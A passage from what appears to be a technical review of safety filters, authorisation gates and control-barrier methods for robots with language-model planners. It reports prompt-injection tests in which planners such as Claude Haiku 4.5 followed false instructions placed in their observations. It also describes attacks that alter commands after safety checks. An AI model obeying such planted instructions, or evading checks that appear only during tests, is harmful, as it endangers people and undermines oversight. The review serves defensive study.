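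One rule, which has the same form as the delivery robot's speed limit, is that the speed level must be at most 3 whenever the terrain is slippery. Before the robot runs, software treats all the rules together as a game between the robot and its surroundings, and looks for a strategy that keeps the rules under any change in the surroundings that the model allows. Because both numbers have a fixed length, there are finitely many cases, and the software can always determine whether such a strategy exists.

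The resulting shield works like a lookup table with a memory. At each step, it passes an action that fits the rules and replaces one that doesn't. The memory lets it enforce rules that depend on earlier steps, such as stopping after several steps of slipping.

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four robot designs in 120 scenarios each. Every scenario lasted 20 simulated seconds, with 50 steps a second.

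| Source of instructions | Violations without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that received explanations of earlier corrections | 356 | 0 |

The zero violations were expected, because a correctly built shield is mathematically guaranteed to prevent any breach of its rules. They are good evidence that the software works, but they don't show whether the rules are sufficient. In a separate test with vague or playful instructions, the shield also cut the robots' average speed by about a third.

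The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, well within the 20 milliseconds available. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated instructions in under 4 milliseconds, which is hard to believe because Berman and colleagues measured response times about a thousand times longer. A real robot could probably run the shield at every step, but not the translation.

All of this happened in simulation, where the robot carries out each approved action exactly. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave sensor noise, contact with the ground and the effects of rounding measurements to later work on hardware.

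### Safe but not authorised

A harmless action may still be one that nobody asked for. Suppose the delivery robot's camera picks up a notice saying that all parcels should go to Room 103. The robot could drive there slowly, without endangering anyone, and give the parcel to the wrong person. A filter that checks only for danger would not block this delivery.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) ties each action to a signed mission. Software turns the operator's request into a structured form that lists the robot, the objects, the permitted actions and places, any numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms the form and signs it digitally with a secret key, without which nobody can realistically forge the signature. The planner may propose anything, but a gate compares each proposed action with the signed mission. For the delivery robot, the mission might cover one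 parcel, the corridor and the front desk, at up to 0.5 m/s, until 14:30.

The gate also records where each piece of information came from. Text from the camera may help the planner understand the scene, but it cannot change the destination. If the front desk really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission. A second, independent gate checks for physical danger, and the robot may act only if both gates agree:

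$$\text{execute} = \text{authorised} \land \text{safe}$$

Chepuri and Srivastava tested two planners by placing false instructions in the observations they received. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, followed them in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In another test, they wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically harmless. As they expected, the safety gate alone accepted all 11. The two gates together rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions, but seven is too few to show how often the system would block normal work.

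The perfect score is not very surprising, because once the software has recorded the proposed destination correctly, comparing it with the signed one is trivial. Mistakes are more likely in the mission itself. In an early run, the mission should have let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but it omitted that condition, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. With the condition added, the gate rejected the same action.

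The tests ended with the gate's decision, and the researchers left carrying out the actions in a simulator or ROS 2 to future work. Their proofs explicitly assume that the attacker has not modified the low-level controller and cannot inject commands after the check. Those assumptions are reasonable for attacks that arrive through the planner, but they exclude a robot body that is compromised or reports false information. The researchers note that if the robot's software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, even a correct gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

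### What each filter has to trust

The trusted part differs from filter to filter, but none of the five measures executed motion independently.

| Filter | What it checks | What it must trust | Does it see executed motion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | Each action, against formulas an expert has verified | The expert, the facts about the world and the predicted effects of actions | No |
| RoboGuard | The plan, against formulas for the current scene | The rule-writing model and the map | No, though the robot's sensors update the map |
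| SafeGate | The command, the plan, and the scene before and after each action | The hazard analysis, the templates and the description of the scene | Indirectly, if the description is accurate |
| SafeTap's shield | Each action, against fixed rules and sensor readings | The rules and the readings | No; its inputs leave out the robot's actual speed |
| AuthGuard-R | Each action, against a signed mission | The mission, the keys, the clock, the estimate of the robot's state, both gates and the low-level controller | No |

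SafeGate's monitor comes closest, since it checks the scene again after each action. On the delivery robot, however, that information would come from the body's own cameras and position estimate, so the monitor would be checking reported rather than actual motion.

Like safety training, a plan filter limits only the commanded speed and leaves the margin $\varepsilon$ unchanged. An untrusted body can undermine the guarantee by supplying false information about the world before the check or by disobeying the command afterwards. The operator can address the false information by giving the filter separate cameras in the corridor, but better information does not prevent the body from disobeying.

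### The argument for separate safety modules

All these filters are outside the planner. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that this separation is essential. They say safety training improves a model's usual behaviour, but with safety training alone, nothing checks the model's output before it reaches the motors when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. They also think no single external check is enough, because limits on distance and force miss dangers such as handing someone a knife, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

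They therefore propose two gates. A decision gate examines plans, and an action gate corrects motion commands with methods such as barrier functions, which the next section explains. Engineers can test, audit and update each gate without retraining the planner.

In the AuthGuard-R trials, the two planners followed false instructions 18% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the type of attack, but the gate applied the same test to every action. An operator could therefore replace the planner without trusting the new one to keep to the mission.

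Kim and colleagues also require the gates to be "non-bypassable", meaning that every command must pass through them before reaching the robot's hardware. The planner's side can ensure this up to the handoff, for instance by giving the planner no other connection to the robot, but not inside the robot body, where the vendor's firmware could ignore or alter an approved command. The gates are a convincing way to contain an unreliable planner, but the argument for them assumes that the hardware executes only approved commands and does so unaltered.

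It is also hard to keep the planner and the filter separate when both are large AI models. Kim and colleagues want the two to share as little training data as possible, but concede that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. A second check adds nothing if it fails whenever the first one does, as with the two speed sensors read by the same software. RoboGuard's main tests used GPT-4o for both the planner and the filter, so the protection came from keeping the user's request away from the rule writer.

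### False alarms, missing rules and delays

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most requests are safe. SafeGate rejected or deferred 6 of the 83 safe commands in its benchmark. Suppose the delivery robot receives 1,000 requests and one is unsafe. At that rate, a filter that catches the unsafe request also holds up about 72 safe ones, so an operator has to review about 73 alarms to find the real one. The operator may well start approving requests without reading them.

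Checking a plan one step at a time can cause some models to raise more false alarms. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) hid harmful actions in household plans and asked six language models to find the harmful plans. Three of the models were fairly good at this when they read the whole plan at once, and 90% to 96% of the plans they flagged were harmful. When they judged one step at a time, with an updated description of the scene, that share fell to between 69% and 81%. They treated innocent steps, such as walking towards a bin, as signs of an attack. The other three models missed more harmful plans when they read the whole plan (two missed about half), and checking step by step helped them. An operator would need to test the particular model before choosing a method.

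Some filters also reject legitimate tasks along with harmful ones. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 long instructions, most of which combined legitimate tasks with a harmful one. To handle a mixed instruction correctly, a system had to complete all the legitimate tasks and no part of the harmful one. RoboGuard handled only 16.5% of the 97 instructions correctly. The researchers' own system, RuleGraph, divides an instruction into parts, plans only for the safe ones and checks the plan against each relevant rule. It handled 83.5% correctly and let no harmful plan through, but it needs many more calls to a language model.

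Rejecting a plan can itself create a danger. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A strict rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its gripper. They suggest letting the robot continue and put the pan down farther away, if the action gate can keep it a metre from the child rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision.

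Missing rules are harder to measure because nobody notices them until something goes wrong. SafeGate prompts the user for a new template when it encounters an unfamiliar hazard, which at least reveals the missing rule. But this works only if the language model has detected the hazard, and the user must then describe how to prevent it.

Finally, an approval can go out of date. RoboGuard calls a language model once per check. If that call takes as long as the planner's own responses, 2.5 to 5 seconds, a person at normal walking pace covers roughly 4 to 7 metres in the meantime, so a corridor that was empty in the map may be occupied when the robot sets off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate impose cautious limits until the decision gate finishes. Most plan filters also do nothing between actions, so if someone steps out of a meeting room halfway through a trip, a faster check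 has to slow the robot down.

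## Correcting motion commands, and what the correction assumes

A motion filter can slow the robot down between the planner's decisions because it does not reason about the task. It compares the requested speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle many times a second, and passes on either the requested speed or a safer one. Control engineers have proved theorems about such filters. Some of these theorems cover the motion the robot carries out as well as the motion it is commanded to make, but they do so by assuming something about the robot body.

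A motion filter works only if the handoff to the robot happens at a low enough level of control. If the vendor's interface accepts speeds, the operator can run the filter on a separate computer and send corrected speeds to the robot. If the interface accepts only destinations, the filter has to run inside the robot, where the vendor's software can bypass it.

### Control barrier functions

Many motion filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and let $d$ be the distance between them in metres:

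$$h = d - 0.5$$

A filter that waited for $h$ to reach zero would act too late, because a moving robot cannot stop instantly. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The engineer chooses the positive number $\alpha$. When the person is far away, $h$ is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As the robot gets closer, $h$ is only allowed to fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all.

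If the person stands still and the robot drives straight at them, $h$ falls at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s when $h$ is 1 metre, and at 0.2 m/s when $h$ is 0.2 metres. A robot that always drives at this limit keeps getting closer to the boundary without crossing it.

The filter should also leave safe commands alone. At each step it looks for the command $u$ that meets the condition and differs least from the requested one:

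$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{requested}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

For a robot driving straight ahead, the corrected speed is the requested speed or $\alpha h$, whichever is lower. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to stop a simulated Segway in front of a wall. If the robot can also move sideways, the same calculation can steer it around the obstacle.

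A person who walks towards the robot makes $h$ fall even if the robot is standing still. The filter can account for this and command the robot to back away. But if the robot is against a wall or slower than the person, no command meets the condition.

### Reachability filters

A barrier filter checks how fast the robot is approaching danger now, whereas a reachability filter computes every state the robot could enter while following a plan. It accepts the plan only if none of those states overlaps an obstacle. Suppose the delivery robot, when told to drive at 0.5 m/s, has always moved at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. After one second it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 metres ahead, and after two seconds, from 0.8 to 1.2 metres. This range grows with time, so the filter may reject a long plan that would probably have been safe.

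In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for robots that GPT-4o steered directly. They had no exact model of how the robots moved, so they first recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space. Their software used these records to estimate how a robot responds to commands and how far its actual response could differ from the estimate.

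GPT-4o then proposed forward and turning speeds for the next three to five steps. When an obstacle was near, the filter computed the region the robot could reach. If that region touched the obstacle, the filter adjusted the speeds until it no longer did. If the filter ran out of time, the robot used the last plan that had passed. Every accepted plan had to end with the robot at a standstill, so there was always a safe plan available. The researchers' proof relies on the robot starting in a safe place where it can stay put, and on it having either a new safe plan or the previous one at every later step.

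Neither a simulated TurtleBot3 nor a small laboratory car called JetRacer collided with anything in the reported tests. The simulated robot could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, while a filter that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 metres and still allowed some collisions. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan.

The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that it can brake to a stop within a known number of steps. Because of the first assumption, the proof does not cover a corridor with people walking in it, though the researchers point to extensions for moving obstacles. They also assume that the limits they estimated from the recorded driving still hold when the robot is in use.

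### Tests on vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier filters between a VLA and a robot arm. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and software locates it with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper. The correction itself takes about a third of a millisecond.

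To test AEGIS, the researchers built SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with obstacles near the target object or in the arm's path. Other researchers later extended it. The results below all come from the same VLA, π0.5, in these scenes or versions of them. Park and colleagues' figures are averages over their four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
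|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Multi-link filter (Agarwal) | Still and moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The groups count collisions differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But every filter prevented most collisions, and none greatly reduced the share of completed tasks.

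The best result is from *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), whose filter protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested AEGIS under their own conditions, where it had about three times as many collisions as VLPSA. On a physical Franka arm, VLPSA corrected commands 150 times a second, using a map from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and $h$ stayed positive throughout.

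*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) also reports physical trials. A small arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

The theorem rules out collisions only if its assumptions hold, so a collision rate of 27% does not contradict it. Hu and colleagues assume that the system picks the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose that obstacle and the gripper. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, and others to parts of the arm that the filter does not guard.

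Outdated information does even more damage. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that received an obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. When the obstacles moved, collisions occurred in 70.8% of episodes on average, only slightly less often than the 76.3% with no filter. Their own filter, KNOWS, tracks every object continuously. It uses the VLA's internal activity to identify which object the arm is reaching for, and treats the rest as obstacles.

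Perfect information would not prevent every collision either. In one of Agarwal's tests with a moving obstacle, the filter allowed collisions in 22.4% of episodes when it used cameras and in 18.4% when it received the obstacle's exact shape and movement. Agarwal lists several other ways the deployed system departs from the theorem. For example, it approximates how each part of the arm will move and holds each command fixed until the next step. If no command meets the condition, it sends the VLA's original command unchanged, whereas KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an empirical result, which seems the right way to read all four rows of the table.

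Wilkinson and colleagues found that the robot body itself can cause the guarantee to fail. Their filter sets joint speeds, and they state that the guarantee extends to the real arm only if the low-level controller follows those speeds closely enough. In the simulator, this assumption sometimes failed even though nobody had tampered with the controller. The arm touched the invisible collision shape around an object, which disrupted the controller's tracking, and the resulting error could carry the arm into the object itself.

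Filters can also cause the VLA to fail at its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, explain that a correction can push the arm into positions that the VLA never saw in training, where its next actions become unreliable. They trained VLAs on demonstrations that reached the same goal by different routes. On a physical arm with a filter, these VLAs completed up to 90% of tasks without a collision, compared with 0% for VLAs with ordinary training. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead corrects a whole sequence of the VLA's actions together, rather than one at a time. In a real-world example, the arm went around a bottle and still finished its task.

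### From planned to executed motion

The basic barrier theorem assumes that the body does exactly what the filter commands. No real robot does, so control theorists have worked out how much protection remains despite *tracking error*, the difference between commanded and executed motion. Three results are especially relevant when someone else supplies the robot's controller.

**Input-to-state safety.** Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, consider a controller that intends to apply a command $k$, while the robot actually receives $k + d$. The disturbance $d$ can vary over time but never exceeds a known size. They show how to design the controller so that the robot stays within a slightly larger set of states than the original safe set. For the delivery robot, if the executed speed never exceeds the commanded speed by more than $\varepsilon$,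 the result is:

$$h \ge -\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

The robot may enter the 0.5-metre zone around the person, but only by a limited distance. This guarantee assumes a known limit on the disturbance and an accurate measurement of the robot's state. Kolathaya and Ames say the guarantee is "less interesting" with large disturbances, because the larger set of states in which the robot is guaranteed to stay then extends far into unsafe territory.

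**Safe velocity tracking.** Molnar and colleagues separate the filter from the controller, much as the handoff does. The filter computes a safe velocity without a detailed model of the robot, and an existing controller tries to match it. They assume the tracking error shrinks exponentially at some rate $\lambda$, and prove that the robot stays safe if it starts far enough from danger and $\lambda$ is greater than $\alpha$, which sets how fast the filter lets the robot approach the boundary.

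Suppose the delivery robot is doing 1.5 m/s in an empty corridor when someone steps out one metre ahead. Now $h$ is 0.5 metres, so with $\alpha = 1$ the filter commands 0.5 m/s, and the initial error $e_0$ is 1 m/s. For a robot driving straight at a person, and an error that starts shrinking immediately, the robot stays out of the 0.5-metre zone if:

$$h_0 \ge \frac{e_0}{\lambda - \alpha}$$

If $\lambda$ is 3 per second, the controller removes 95% of the error within a second, and the robot needs $1/(3-1) = 0.5$ metres, which is exactly what it has. If $\lambda$ is 2 per second, the robot needs 1 metre, so the guarantee no longer applies.

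Molnar and colleagues tested the method on a racing drone and a Unitree A1 robot dog, and both avoided obstacles at known positions. External cameras helped measure the drone's position, but the dog estimated its position from its leg movements, on the assumption that its feet did not slip. If the body were untrusted, that estimate would be the body's own report of its motion, and the filter could compute the wrong $h$ from it.

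Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) point out in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* that engineers often do not know $\lambda$ for a robot's built-in controller. They estimate it from data with a neural network and allow for the controller sometimes tracking worse than estimated. Tests on a UR5e industrial arm showed that the approach can work, but the guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the data.

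**Tracking error bound.** *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lets a planner use a very simple model of a robot and computes in advance how far the real robot could ever stray from the plan. A longer paper of the same name (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) explains the calculation as a pursuit game in which a detailed model of the robot chases the simple one. The calculation assumes that the simple model moves to escape and that disturbances such as wind push the detailed model as far off course as they can. The tracking error bound is the greatest distance that can open up between the two models. The planner enlarges every obstacle by that distance, so any path it finds leaves enough room for error.

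The calculation also produces a controller, which the robot must use whenever it is about to exceed the bound. The guarantee therefore assumes that the detailed model is accurate, that disturbances stay within fixed limits, and that the robot applies this controller when required. The robot must also detect obstacles in time.

FaSTrack plans for the worst possible disturbance, but this does not cover a hostile robot body, because the disturbance it assumes is much weaker than an intruder would be. In one of the 2021 examples, a car can accelerate or brake at up to 0.5 units, while the disturbance can change its acceleration by at most 0.2, so the controller can always counteract it. An intruder in the motor firmware would control the full 0.5, leaving the controller no means to respond.

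### Three robot bodies and one person

Suppose the delivery robot starts two metres from someone standing still and heads straight for them, so $h$ starts at 1.5 metres. The operator's limit of 0.5 m/s applies within two metres, so the filter commands the lower of 0.5 m/s and $\alpha h$, with $\alpha = 1$ per second. The table shows $h$ for a body that follows commands exactly, one that always moves 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, and one that ignores its commands and drives at 1.5 m/s.

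| Time | Exact body | Body 0.1 m/s too fast | Body that ignores commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 1.50 m |
| 1 second | 1.00 m | 0.90 m | 0 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.50 m | 0.33 m | Has hit the person |
| 4 seconds | 0.07 m | −0.04 m | Has hit the person |
| Eventually | Approaches 0 m | Approaches −0.10 m | Has hit the person |

The body that is slightly too fast enters the 0.5-metre zone by no more than $\varepsilon/\alpha$, which is 0.1 metres here. Near that point the filter commands the robot to back away at almost 0.1 m/s, and the error of 0.1 m/s cancels this out. The operator can keep the robot at least 0.5 metres from the person despite the error by defining $h$ as $d - 0.6$.

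This works only if the filter can command the robot to reverse. If the lowest speed the filter can command is zero, the same error makes the robot creep forward at 0.1 m/s until it touches the person. A guarantee for a robot that cannot reverse therefore needs another assumption, such as that a stop command produces no movement.

A larger $\alpha$ reduces the possible intrusion, but the robot approaches faster and needs a faster controller. With $\alpha = 2$, the intrusion could reach 0.05 metres, and Molnar and colleagues' condition requires a controller with $\lambda$ above 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the controller can be slower, but the intrusion could reach 0.2 metres.

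If the body ignores its commands, $h$ reaches zero after one second, and the robot hits the person a third of a second later. The planner would typically not have responded even once by then. The filter works correctly throughout: it commands 0.5 m/s at first, then lower speeds, and finally reverse motion. A larger zone would only delay the collision, because the body would keep driving.

### Which bodies a tracking bound covers

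A tracking bound can cover a faulty body if the fault is no worse than the bound allows. For example, the error of the robot with the wrong wheels shrinks as the filter lowers the speed, so the robot never enters the 0.5-metre zone, although it breaks the operator's speed limit. But a bound based on robots without faults does not cover a motor that jams at full power.

A tracking bound does not cover a compromised body, because an intruder who controls the motors also controls the tracking error. The bound holds only if something the intruder cannot change keeps the error small, such as a separate device that limits the motors' speed. A later section describes such devices and trusted backup controllers.

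It also does not cover a dishonest body, even one that has passed extensive tests. Suppose an operator runs 3,000 test drives and the tracking error never exceeds 0.1 m/s. If later drives resemble the tests, the operator can be 95% confident that the error will exceed 0.1 m/s in fewer than one drive in a thousand. But that figure does not apply to firmware built to behave well only during tests, and another 3,000 test drives would not reveal the problem.

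Better mathematics cannot close this gap, because the theorems assume the bound and cannot enforce it. Hafez and colleagues' 600 recorded steps and Shen and colleagues' estimate of $\lambda$ both describe how a body behaved while someone was recording it. Even an honest vendor can make such measurements obsolete with a software update that changes how the controller responds, so an operator should at least repeat the tests after every update. To check whether the bound still holds during a delivery, the operator has to measure the tracking error as the robot drives, using sensors that the robot's software cannot falsify.

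## How a command can change after it has been checked

A filter approves a command at one moment and the motors act on it slightly later. Anything that handles the command in between could change it, a weakness that security engineers call a gap between time of check and time of use. Suppose someone steps into the corridor while the delivery robot is driving at 1.5 m/s, and a motion filter on the operator's own computer cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. The new command still has to pass through four places:

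1. The network link to the robot, here a wireless connection.
2. The middleware, such as ROS 2.
3. The vendor's software, which turns 0.5 m/s into about 1.6 turns a second for wheels 10 cm across.
4. The motor controller, meaning the electronics and firmware that drive each wheel.

Research on robots with AI planners seldom covers attacks on motor control. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that manipulate the language model and explicitly excludes attacks on motor control. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older experiments on surgical and industrial robots without AI planners. It is still relevant because a motor controller handles a command the same way whether a person or an AI model issued it.

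### On the network link

Nagaraja and colleagues checked each crossing in their diagram against a standard list of threats. On the wireless link between server and robot, an attacker could alter a command, or record a valid one and send it again when it is no longer safe. The attacker could also impersonate the server to the robot, or the robot to the server. Jamming the link alone may be dangerous, because a robot without a fail-safe might continue its last action indefinitely. The team analysed a design and did not test a robot, so the findings show what could happen but not how often.

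In the delivery example, any of the four kinds of interference can make the robot pass the person at full speed.

| Interference | What the robot receives | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | A command for 1.5 m/s | A digital signature, which no longer matches the command |
| Replay | The command for 0.5 m/s, then an old but genuine one for 1.5 m/s | A counter, which reveals that the second command is old |
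| Delay | The command for 0.5 m/s, two seconds late and three metres too far on | A timeout that stops the robot when no new command arrives |
| Dropping | Nothing | The same timeout |

The signed missions that Chepuri and Srivastava designed already include some of these defences. Besides the robot's name and the expiry time, each mission contains a number that the gate accepts only once. A motion filter could protect each speed command in a similar way, with a counter $n$ that rises every time. The robot would then accept a command at time $t$ only if four conditions hold:

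$$\text{signature valid} \;\land\; \text{robot matches} \;\land\; n > n_{\text{last}} \;\land\; t \le t_{\text{expiry}}$$

These conditions reject the altered and replayed commands, but they do not help with delay. If the robot discards a late command to slow down, it keeps driving at 1.5 m/s, so it also needs the timeout. If the filter sends ten commands a second and the robot starts braking after 0.25 seconds without a valid one, it can miss one message without braking, but it travels about 38 cm before the timeout takes effect. A shorter timeout reduces that distance but causes more unnecessary stops on a poor connection.

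Signatures can also help investigators after an accident. Nagaraja and colleagues found that no component in their design kept tamper-evident logs, so nobody could determine whether an unsafe movement began with the operator, the language model, a sensor or the network. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate links its log entries cryptographically, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. With a log like this, the delivery robot's operator could show that the filter had approved 0.5 m/s, but not how fast the wheels turned.

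### In the middleware

The original ROS had no way to authenticate messages. As *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) explains, an attacker could record its traffic and replay it later. ROS 2 offers optional security tools called SROS2. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), these tools authenticate programs, encrypt messages and control which message channels each program may use. On the delivery robot, they could let the navigation program send speeds and block the camera program from sending them.

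The survey reports that in 2022 Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS2 that let unauthorised programs keep their access, and that in 2025 other researchers demonstrated a supply-chain attack on it. It also cites the security company Alias Robotics, which counted more than 640 services in 34 countries that use the same kind of messaging as ROS 2 and can be reached from the public internet. *Securing Swarms* (2025) cautions that SROS2 alone does not make a robot secure.

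Even if SROS2 works perfectly, it protects a message only once it enters the security layer. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by a malicious third-party package already running on the control computer, with ordinary user rights and no stolen keys. In all 100 trials with SROS2 switched on, a physical Franka arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's display showed the normal task. The package had changed the commands before SROS2 encrypted them, so they arrived as authentic messages.

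The assumption about the malicious package is plausible. The researchers counted 74.7 million downloads of ready-made ROS software bundles, and about a tenth came from outside the main verified publishers, though those bundles were not necessarily malicious. They reported the problem to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged it. To protect sensor data, the researchers propose that trusted hardware sign each reading, together with a counter, when it is taken.

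Commands also need to be signed. If the delivery robot's filter signs a command of 0.5 m/s on the operator's computer, a malicious package on the robot cannot change it to 1.5 m/s without invalidating the signature. But a malicious package on the operator's computer could change the command before the filter signs it, so that computer should run as little other software as possible.

### In the vendor's software

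A valid signature shows that the command arrived intact, but not that the body obeyed it. If the filter signs a command to drive at 0.5 m/s, the vendor's software still has to convert that speed into a turning rate for the wheels, in this case 1.6 turns per second, and the signature doesn't cover the converted value. If the software passes on 4.8 turns per second instead, the robot drives at 1.5 m/s even though the command it received was valid.

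*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates such a change on RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. The robot's software turns the surgeon's hand movements into motor commands and checks them against fixed limits. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already broken into the control computer, and they altered the commands after the check. This could make the arm jump a few millimetres within a few milliseconds or make the robot halt unexpectedly.

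The timing of the change mattered. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues had earlier attacked the network link to the same type of robot in *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015). As Alemzadeh and colleagues recount, delayed or lost messages could make the arm move jerkily, but when messages altered before the check led to excessive motor commands, the safety software detected the problem and stopped the robot.

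Alemzadeh and colleagues' defence uses a mathematical model of the motors and the three main joints to predict what each command would do to the arm. Each prediction takes about 0.01 milliseconds, and the robot sends a command every millisecond. If the model predicts a jump of more than a millimetre within one or two milliseconds, the system can block the command or stop the robot. This limit is based on surgeons' advice. The researchers compared the defence with the robot's existing checks in almost 3,300 test runs, mostly or entirely in simulation.

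| What the attacker altered | Detector | Harmful cases detected | False alarms in harmless cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's inputs, after the software received them | Predictive model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| The surgeon's inputs, after the software received them | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Motor commands, after the safety check | Predictive model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
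| Motor commands, after the safety check | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The model's average accuracy was 90%, only slightly better than the existing checks, but it missed far fewer harmful cases. It could also intervene before the arm moved, whereas the existing checks reacted only once the damage was under way. But it raised a false alarm in about one harmless case in eight, and stopping a surgical robot during an operation is also risky.

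A decade later, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) again treated the step after the safety check as a point of attack in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*. They added simulated tampering to recordings of the robot and measured how far the instrument's tip had to deviate before a monitor could detect it. The threshold was 0.53 mm for altered motor commands, which is within the clinical tolerance of 1 mm, and 2.85 mm for an altered target position.

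The second figure is worse because the robot follows the false target accurately, which leaves little tracking error to detect. Likewise, if the delivery robot's command is changed from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s before reaching the controller, a good controller drives at 0.8 m/s and detects no error. A monitor therefore has to compare the robot's motion with the command the filter approved, not the one the controller received.

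Zhang and colleagues' figures are also optimistic for practical use. They count a deviation as detectable if the monitor ranks a tampered moment as more suspicious than a normal one nine times out of ten. Their monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even one false alarm per thousand decisions would produce about 16 false alarms an hour.

### When the settings change instead

An intruder can also leave the command alone and change the settings that determine its effect. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, took full control of the computers that run a factory arm made by ABB, working over the network and without a valid login. They describe five classes of attack:

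| What the attacker changes | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Settings of the control loop | The arm moves imprecisely, overshoots or exceeds safe forces |
| Calibration data | A joint moves unexpectedly, because the controller misjudges its position |
| The task program | The robot makes defective products |
| The robot's actual state | The robot switches to automatic mode without the operator's knowledge |
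| The state shown to the operator | The operator approaches a robot that seems to be off |

The first four can reduce accuracy, endanger people and damage the robot. The fifth affects only safety, but it means that looking at the display before stepping closer no longer protects people.

The researchers demonstrated two of these effects on the arm. With altered settings, it strayed from a straight line by just under 2 mm, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. In the other test, the handheld control unit showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. They did not try to wreck the arm, but a technician who looked at their altered calibration files confirmed that using them would have wrecked it.

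ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them. However, owners are slow to install patches because they worry about downtime and new faults. According to a follow-up paper, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, many of these machines are legacy systems designed on the assumption that their components and networks can be trusted, a problem that patches do not solve.

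Quarta and colleagues recommend that vendors sign firmware and that customers sign their own programs and settings. The delivery robot with the wrong wheel size in its settings would drive too fast even on a correctly signed command, so the settings need signatures too. Signatures would stop an intruder from changing the wheel size, but they wouldn't stop a vendor from signing the wrong size, by mistake or on purpose.

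### At the motor controller

Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the last check as close to the motors as possible. An attacker would then have to compromise hardware, which is harder to reach than the control software. On RAVEN II, the last suitable place is a small chip on the board between the computer and the motor controllers. That chip may be too weak to run their predictive model, so they suggest adding a trusted hardware module. Feng and colleagues also call for hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands during execution.

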